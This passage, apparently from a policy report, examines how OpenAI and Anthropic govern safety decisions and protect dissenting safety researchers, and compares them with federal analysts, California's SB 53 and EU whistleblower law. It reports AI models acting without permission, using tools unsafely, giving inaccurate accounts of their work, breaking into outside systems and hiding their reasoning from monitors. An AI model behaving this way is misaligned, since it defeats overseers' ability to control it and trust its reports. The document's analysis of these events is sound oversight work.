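OpenAI also has a stronger arrangement. Since October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the company, with the power to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even one that company policy would permit. The restructuring terms put the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The committee can therefore act on a researcher's concerns without the chief executive's agreement.

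Before it restructured, OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. It agreed that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security, and that it would give notice before significant changes to its governance. These promises bind OpenAI more tightly than its safety framework does, because a public official outside the company can act on them. A researcher cannot enforce them herself. She depends on the committee hearing about a problem in time, and much of its information presumably comes from the executives she disagrees with.

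Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board, a power phased in over several years. It has no direct say over a particular model, so trustees who thought a launch reckless would have to work through the directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model, and then informed the board and the trust.

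The trust can also lose its powers. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. One argument for this is that the design was experimental and the trustees might turn out to be incompetent. But it also means that enough investors could together remove the people meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Anthropic and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but safety researchers and the public cannot.

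### Promises that the companies changed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so this was in effect the team's budget. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised share.

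The pledge was a sentence in an announcement. It did not specify how much the team would get each year or who would check, and nobody on the team could have taken OpenAI to court over it. The team's position was similar to that of Homeland Security's civil rights office after March 2025, except that the office still had a statute behind it and the team did not.

Anthropic changed a more central promise. Its original safety framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

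This is a serious argument, and a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do may have been a poor one. But the change would have hurt a researcher who had relied on that promise. In January she could have told her manager that the company's own policy required a pause. In March she would also have had to show that Anthropic was far enough ahead of its competitors to pause, which she is badly placed to judge. Her managers would have made her case harder without disputing any of her findings. A law like SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks but still lets them decide most of what those frameworks contain.

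### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Staff without statutory authority do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release.

OpenAI built the model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had improved in other respects, and gave up less often on hard tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged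 a trade-off but said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not publicly identify.

There is a good case for crediting the staff. Researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, and OpenAI gave those internal tests as its reason for cancelling a launch planned for the following month. It could have released the model with a warning in the system card, and many customers might not have noticed the problem for some time.

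But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and another had got into an Australian health database. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It would have been hard to defend releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions a week later.

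The delay may also have had political value. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have each cited their companies' voluntary pauses when calling for tighter rules on advanced AI. The defect was also partly a commercial problem, because a business that hands a long task to a model wants an accurate account of what the model did. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra during the delay.

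The most likely explanation combines the two. Staff supplied the finding, and outside events had made it risky to ignore, which is how Taylor thought environmental analysts got their way. There is no public sign of a disagreement. Mint, Rai and NDTV Profit all attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming the person or committee that made it, and Jain is a senior manager, not a junior researcher whom others had overruled. If the chief executive agreed with the safety team, the episode did not test what happens when he disagrees with it.

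It is still good evidence that internal tests can stop a release at OpenAI when its leaders are worried. It would be clearer whether the staff have any authority of their own if executives had wanted to launch a model and been unable to, or if the same test results had stopped a model during a quiet month. OpenAI also set the bar that Jain mentioned, and it had been rewriting its safety rules since August.

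### What to look for in a founding document

An advocate should start with the amendment clause, to find out who can vote to change her mandate and whether anyone outside her employer must agree or be notified first. OpenAI's commitment to notify the attorneys general, for example, gives them time to object. A safety framework that management can revise with the board's approval protects her much less, however strict its current wording. She should also check whether her authority comes from several documents, since the part she uses most may be in the weakest one. NEPA's analysts learned this when the council rescinded its regulations, leaving only the statute in place.

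She then needs to know who can enforce the document and whether they have a reason to. Shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, but they may be the people who gain most from an early launch. An attorney general doesn't have that stake, but has many other cases and may not pursue this one. The most useful clause makes her assessment a condition of the decision, because anyone who can challenge the decision can then object if the assessment is missing.

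Finally, the advocate needs funding, and a separate budget line helps only if managers can't move the money. According to Roll Call, Senator Patty Murray said that Homeland Security's secretary had moved the oversight offices' money in 2025, and the spending bill of January 2026 would have restricted the practice while also cutting the offices' funding. At an AI developer, the equivalent is a stated amount of staff and computing power for each year, with a named person who reports how much the team received. If the founding document doesn't state an amount, the advocate can ask what her team got last year and who can cut it.

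## Checking who can be dismissed for dissent

An employer can dismiss an internal safety advocate while leaving her team's mandate and budget intact. Some of her colleagues will then argue less. It therefore matters who can dismiss an advocate, what reason they must give, and whether anyone independent can check that reason.

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for dissent. They give another reason, which may well be true, and most legal protection consists of ways to test that reason. The test differs for a tenured federal analyst, a federal employee without tenure, a researcher in California and a researcher in the European Union. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a useful case for comparing the four tests because the two sides still dispute the motive.

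### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI on AI safety and on making its models follow human intentions. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute became public a week later, when they posted a letter addressed to the company's safety leadership.

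Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all been outspoken. Many current models write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before they answer, and people who read it can sometimes catch a model misbehaving. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose scratchpads people cannot read. He discussed the idea with a senior executive and a board member, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he complained internally that METR might not get enough access. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

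On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the officers named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. The officers found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

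The three fired researchers each report a different explanation from OpenAI. Korbak wrote that the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reprints. Balesni says his managers accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman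 told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves Wang's dismissal without a specific public explanation.

OpenAI denies that it fired the researchers for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their statement at length. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

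There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's account. A suspected leak came first, the investigators questioned other people too, and most companies would worry about self-deleting messages to a suspected leaker. OpenAI may also have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the design it wanted to protect. But Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help with the investigation that Korbak worked on. Korbak also describes disappearing messages as a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

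Both accounts could be partly true. Managers can investigate a leak sincerely and still find it easier to distrust people who have given them trouble. Balesni has said part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation" by people short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called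 "absolutely false". People who lose their jobs often dispute the reason, so these cases are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. But current OpenAI researchers cannot tell from them which conversations are safe to have.

### The same dismissal at a federal agency

Suppose Korbak had been an analyst at a dam-building agency and had completed his probation, which is roughly what tenure means in the US civil service. Before firing him for misconduct, the agency would normally have had to give him 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, let him see the evidence, and allow him at least seven days to reply, with a lawyer if he wanted one. It would then have had to put its decision in writing.

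He could have appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal tribunal for civil servants. The agency would then have had to prove that the misconduct probably happened and that dismissal was a reasonable penalty. An agency can also dismiss an employee for poor performance, which requires less proof, but it must first give the employee a chance to improve.

Whistleblower law would have given him a second defence. If he could show that a protected disclosure contributed to his dismissal, the agency would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The disclosure can concern a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. He can make it to almost anyone, including a journalist or an outside scientist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Since 2012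 the law has also covered disclosures that employees make as part of their normal duties, which matters for someone whose job is to raise objections.

Even with tenure, an analyst who takes her case all the way to a ruling will probably lose. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, counted three wins for them in more than 200 cases that the main federal appeals court for such disputes decided on the merits between 1994 and 2012. Congress strengthened the law in 2012 partly because of that court's record, so the odds may have improved. The Board's judges typically dismiss more than half of all initial appeals without reaching the merits, and side with the agency in about four-fifths of those they decide on the merits. Strong cases often settle, so these figures understate what employees get.

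The Board has also been unreliable. From January 2017 to March 2022, it lacked the two members it needs to decide cases, and it built up a backlog of more than 3,500 cases. President Trump removed Board member Cathy Harris in February 2025. The Board lost its quorum again that spring and regained it only in October, when the Senate confirmed a new member. That December, a federal appeals court held that the president could remove Board members without cause. An analyst's final appeal may therefore go to people whose jobs depend on the same president who oversees the agency that fired her.

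Tenure also gives little protection to an analyst whose agency abolishes her job. In 2025, Homeland Security eliminated the positions in its civil rights office, so it did not have to prove misconduct by anyone who worked there.

### Federal employees without tenure

The government has begun to withdraw these protections from some career staff. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment rules for federal agencies, issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career employees whose positions are confidential or involve making or advocating policy. Employees in this category are at-will. The White House expected to move about 50,000 people into it, out of 2.1 million, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* (2026). The rule took effect in March, and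 President Trump moved the first group of about 8,000 in June.

If Korbak had been in this category, he could have been dismissed in much the same way. Federal News Network's *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports that OPM calls the procedure a "one-step action" and does not require agencies to give notice. OPM does instruct managers in its guidance to be fair, to base a dismissal on performance, conduct or another reason related to the job or mission, and to document what the employee did wrong, but Korbak could not have appealed to the Board.

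He would also lose access to the Office of Special Counsel, which usually investigates retaliation independently. National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) says that each agency now writes its own policy for these complaints, and that OPM's template gives the decision to the agency's general counsel, who reports to the head of the agency that fired the employee. OPM officials say employees can still go to federal court over discrimination or retaliation, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

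OPM justified the change by saying that agencies could not easily remove people who performed badly or obstructed a president's policies. Its director, Scott Kupor, said that employees remain free to disagree, so long as they do not "actively thwart or undermine" the president's priorities. Any organisation needs some distinction between disagreement and obstruction. But an environmental analyst's bargaining power comes from being able to refuse to write a weak chapter, and a manager with a deadline could easily call that obstruction. Under the new rule, the agency is the first to judge whether the refusal was obstruction.

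A field biologist probably doesn't hold a policy position, but the official who runs an agency's environmental reviews might. Outsiders have struggled to find out which jobs are affected. Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, reported in July that the administration had published little documentation of the jobs it moved into Schedule P/C. (Schedule F was the name of the 2020 version.) By August agencies were advertising vacancies as at-will posts or as posts they planned to convert, according to a Partnership for Public Service analysis that Wagner (2026) describes in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*. Several organisations, including an association of federal employees and retirees, had sued over the category by June, so a court may yet restore these employees' job protections.

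### What California law gives a researcher

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California law presumes that employment is at will. A researcher who challenges her dismissal there has to prove that a legal exception applies.

The broadest exception, in the state's Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law, either to a government body or to someone at the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. If the company punishes her within 90 days of the report, the court presumes retaliation, but the company can rebut that presumption.

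SB 53 added a protection for employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports that the developer has breached SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

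An employee can take such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. If a developer retaliates, the employee can ask a court for an injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

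Critics objected that late amendments had narrowed these clauses. Earlier drafts protected all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on serious risks. Under the final text, an engineer outside the safety team who finds a dangerous result has to rely on the general Labor Code, which applies only to suspected violations of law. Focusing on the people who assess risk makes some sense, since they are the most likely to see it. But OpenAI's agents ran on systems that many other staff maintained, and a company can decide which employees count as responsible for risk.

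Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably count as covered employees, but the rest of a claim would be harder to establish. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contacts with outsiders, and neither METR nor Greenblatt is on SB 53's list of recipients. The three would have to argue that the real reason was what they had told managers and directors, and show that those warnings described a specific and substantial danger. A concern that future models may hide their reasoning is serious, but a judge could easily find it too general. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove its version of events with evidence, which it has not had to do in public.

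### What EU law gives a researcher

A researcher at a developer's office in Dublin or Paris would start in a better position, because employers in most EU countries need a valid reason to dismiss someone who has finished probation. She could also rely on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which since August 2026 has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

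The directive reverses the usual burden of proof. A whistleblower has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court then presumes that the report caused the harm, and the employer must prove that it had another justified reason. The protection is wider than SB 53's because it extends to contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff.

A whistleblower in France can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. She may go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or immediately if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. A private conversation with an outside evaluator fits none of these routes very well. Korbak's Signal messages might therefore have left him open to dismissal in France too, though a French court would at least have asked OpenAI to specify what was wrong with them.

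### Dangers that break no law

The directive and California's Labor Code both protect people who report breaches of the law, but an internal safety advocate seldom finds a breach. Suppose she tests a model before launch and finds that it sometimes encourages suicidal users. The company may be free to release it anyway, in which case a law against retaliation for reporting violations would not protect her, even if her warning were correct and important.

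Current and former staff of frontier AI companies argued in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. SB 53 fills part of that gap because its danger clause applies even when no law has been broken. But it would not help with concerns about the suicidal users, because they would be harmed one at a time rather than in a single catastrophe.

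Legislatures have some reason to protect reports of legal violations rather than reports of danger. A judge can compare what a company did with what a statute requires, whereas danger is partly a matter of opinion. If reports of danger were protected, a researcher who predicted disaster before every launch might become impossible to dismiss. But US federal employees have had protection for reporting substantial and specific dangers since 1978, and the low success rate of their appeals gives little reason to think that it covers every alarmist. The usual solution is to require a reasonable belief, which means the employee can be wrong but must have evidence that would persuade a sensible colleague.

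The federal clause also has a gap that affects environmental analysts. A biologist who warns that a dam will wipe out a salmon run is not describing a danger to public health or safety. If the agency has the legal power to build the dam, her objection is mostly a disagreement about policy, which whistleblower law does not protect. She has to rely on the ordinary rules about notice, evidence and appeal, which Schedule Policy/Career removes.

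When a law requires a safety practice, more warnings count as reports of violations. Under SB 53, for example, an employee who says her company skipped a test promised in its safety framework is reporting a violation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be unlawful in Europe even if the model isn't banned.

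The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one broke a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and move the case to a federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

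The bill would have clearly improved protection for Balesni's warnings to executives, but it covers reports to managers, regulators and Congress, so his conversations with outside researchers would still have been a risk. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Pressure on OpenAI after the firings

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also wanted to know whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that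 the lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November.

A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, and OpenAI could decline to answer. But *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will gain the power to issue subpoenas in January. A committee could then demand the file from the leak investigation. Whether it does will depend on politics, and the demand would come at least three months after the researchers lost their jobs.

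California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The claims he announced are about testing and monitoring, so the case may never address the dismissals. But SB 53 lets safety staff report to his office, among other places, and the lawsuit gives them some evidence that the office is interested.

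The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR, but on the day of California's lawsuit the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. All three researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the engagements are short pilots without access to the company's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits which employees the assessors may talk to. One assessor, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

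That restriction protects trade secrets and perhaps keeps gossip out of reports. But it also makes candid employees more important, because an assessor with limited access needs someone to tell it where to look. Wang has said she worries that staff will now be too afraid to do so.

### Signs that a protection works

An advocate can test her own position by asking whether her manager would have to put the reasons for dismissing her in writing, and whether she could respond before the dismissal took effect. A company could offer these protections without a new statute by promising, in a safety researcher's contract, written reasons and a hearing before someone her managers cannot remove. At OpenAI, the obvious candidate to hold such hearings is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that controls the company. The three researchers wrote to that committee only after they had lost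 their jobs.

An internal safety advocate also needs a written rule about what she can tell outsiders. When Anthropic gave METR access to its systems, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A rule like that restricts what she can say, but she can read it before she speaks. "Breach of trust" is much less useful to her as a ground for dismissal, because a manager can decide afterwards what it covers. Korbak, who says that dealing with auditors was his job, has made the seemingly modest request that companies set clear rules on how staff may deal with them.

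A safety advocate can test an employer's non-retaliation policy by checking whether each of her last three warnings at work concerned a protected subject and went to a protected recipient. If the policy covers only "violations", and her warnings were about lawful but dangerous launches, it would not have protected her.

Finally, she can ask what happened to earlier dissenters. It is a good sign if several people opposed a launch in writing and still have their jobs two years later, especially if one has since been promoted. An employer that cannot name any may never have had a serious disagreement, so she should also ask how many complaints its internal channel received last year and how many led to a change.

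## Checking confidentiality agreements, equity and the power to quit

Even an internal safety advocate who leaves by choice may be penalized for speaking out, especially if an AI developer controls shares that make up most of her wealth. A federal analyst has much less money at stake, but she has fewer other employers to choose from if she quits.

### How a company can tie shares to silence

A nondisclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal confidential information. Technology companies commonly use them, since an engineer could otherwise take a design to a competitor. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, including criticism based on facts that are already public. A researcher who has signed only a nondisclosure agreement can call her former employer reckless as long as she gives away no secrets, but she can't if she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement.

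AI developers pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights in the company. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she keeps $2 million and forfeits the rest. The unvested half gives her a reason to stay on good terms with her managers. She has already earned the vested half, so one would expect it to be as safe as last year's salary.

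A company can put the vested half of her equity back at risk by writing into the equity documents that she keeps those shares only if she signs a release when she leaves. It can then put a non-disparagement clause in the release. She may not see the release until her last week, when refusing to sign would cost her $2 million. A private company can also pressure her less openly, because it usually controls when former staff may sell their shares.

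### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign its exit agreement. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the equity he thought he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

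Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. The agreement forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign or lose their vested units, OpenAI's version of shares. More than 500 people may have signed. They could not warn their colleagues, which helps to explain why the terms lasted so long.

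OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping powers, Business Insider reported. Altman may have signed a stack of incorporation papers without reading them closely. That defence is harder to make for Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. According to Vox passages reproduced by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon said his team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, but his signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the condition.

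OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement. It also released former staff from the clause, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, in which case the threat alone had kept people quiet. Bullock and Arnold (2025) similarly argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that nondisclosure agreements can deter people even if a court would refuse to enforce them. They add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could have proposed the same terms.

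### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies not to punish risk-related criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". It also asked for anonymous reporting channels and a culture that allowed open criticism.

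Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could reasonably fear that this would expose its trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information. That category also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. His distinction answers much of the objection, although a description of a dangerous model may reveal both kinds of information.

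In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before disclosing information to federal authorities. The SEC forbids companies to obstruct reports to it, so the complainants could challenge the contracts without proving that any model was dangerous. The SEC has not announced any action. Five senators also wrote to Altman in July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed provisions that could penalise staff for raising concerns.

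### What the developers' policies say now

In its Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they can always report to outside authorities, including Congress, the SEC and California's attorney general, without notifying the company first. The policy defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that a model, product or service could harm customers, third parties or society. That definition would cover a researcher who thinks a lawful launch will hurt suicidal users, though most whistleblower statutes would not cover that researcher.

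The policy gives staff much less freedom to talk to anyone who is not a public authority. It treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the press, and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. A researcher who talks to METR therefore depends on whatever permission OpenAI has given her. Tomek Korbak once posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI dismissed him in October 2026 over contacts with outsiders, and denies that his criticism was the reason.

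OpenAI also has a weaker process for safety concerns than for accusations of fraud. For suspected misconduct, it normally assigns an investigator and gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may pass the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The team may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. AIWI warns that internal policies generally give staff no enforceable rights if their contracts let the company dismiss them at will.

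Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. It has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. According to AIWI, that policy leaves other misconduct and violations of law to separate policies, which Anthropic had not made public.

Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scores companies on whether they have said clearly that their agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. In its January 2026 index, as AIWI reports, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI zero. A zero means the company has published no such assurance, so its contracts may be less restrictive than the score suggests. But Meta does enforce non-disparagement terms. A British MP said in 2025 that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former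 policy director at Facebook, faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order Meta had obtained to stop her disparaging the company. Meta responded, according to the Future of Life Institute, that she had signed voluntarily.

California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from using contracts to block the reports that the law protects, but it does not cover a researcher's disclosures to a journalist.

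### What a federal analyst signs

A federal analyst owns no part of her agency, and anyone can look up her salary range in the government's published pay tables. The nearest thing she has to equity is her pension, which vests after five years. Her managers cannot make it depend on her silence, and the government can generally take it away only after a conviction for certain serious crimes, most of them against national security.

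Agencies use nondisclosure agreements, for example to protect classified or commercially sensitive information. Since 2012, federal law has required each agreement to include a statement that it does not override employees' whistleblower rights, including the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. An agency may not enforce an agreement that lacks the statement. These rights have become harder for employees in Schedule Policy/Career to enforce.

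### What each would lose

Suppose both women criticise their employers and lose their jobs. The analyst earns $120,000 a year. The researcher earns $400,000 and has $2 million in vested shares and $1.5 million in unvested ones. Each finds a new job at the same salary after six months. These figures are illustrative and leave out tax and legal fees.

| | Federal analyst | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
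| Salary lost in six months | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Unvested shares lost | None | $1.5 million |
| Total | $60,000 | $1.7 million |
| Total in years of salary | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| Further loss if vested shares depend on silence | None | $2 million |

If each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, speaking up has an expected cost of $6,000 for the analyst and $170,000 for the researcher. Under terms like OpenAI's old ones, the researcher would risk another $2 million if she kept criticising the company after she left.

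The result depends heavily on how easily each can find comparable work. If a rival hires the researcher immediately and replaces her unvested shares, she loses almost nothing. If the analyst specializes in salmon and few other employers need that expertise, she might be out of work for two years and lose $240,000. The researcher can also live on her vested shares while she looks for a job, provided she can sell some of them. So although equity discourages dissent while the company can still withhold it, shares she securely owns can give her the money to act independently.

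Even secure shares give her a reason to hope the company does well. If her warning reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, her $3.5 million holding would lose $35,000. Dismissal would cost her much more, but years of owning shares may also affect which risks she finds convincing.

### The power to quit

Few people can do advanced AI research, and California, where several developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who both signed the "Right to Warn" letter after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that companies respond to staff pressure partly because they fear employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent.

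Employees have forced OpenAI to act before, but the power to quit helps safety advocates only if enough of their colleagues agree with them. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was back within days. Many of the staff owned equity in the company, and they used their power against directors who were trying to restrain its chief executive. Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, a leader of the Superalignment team, apparently did not sign.

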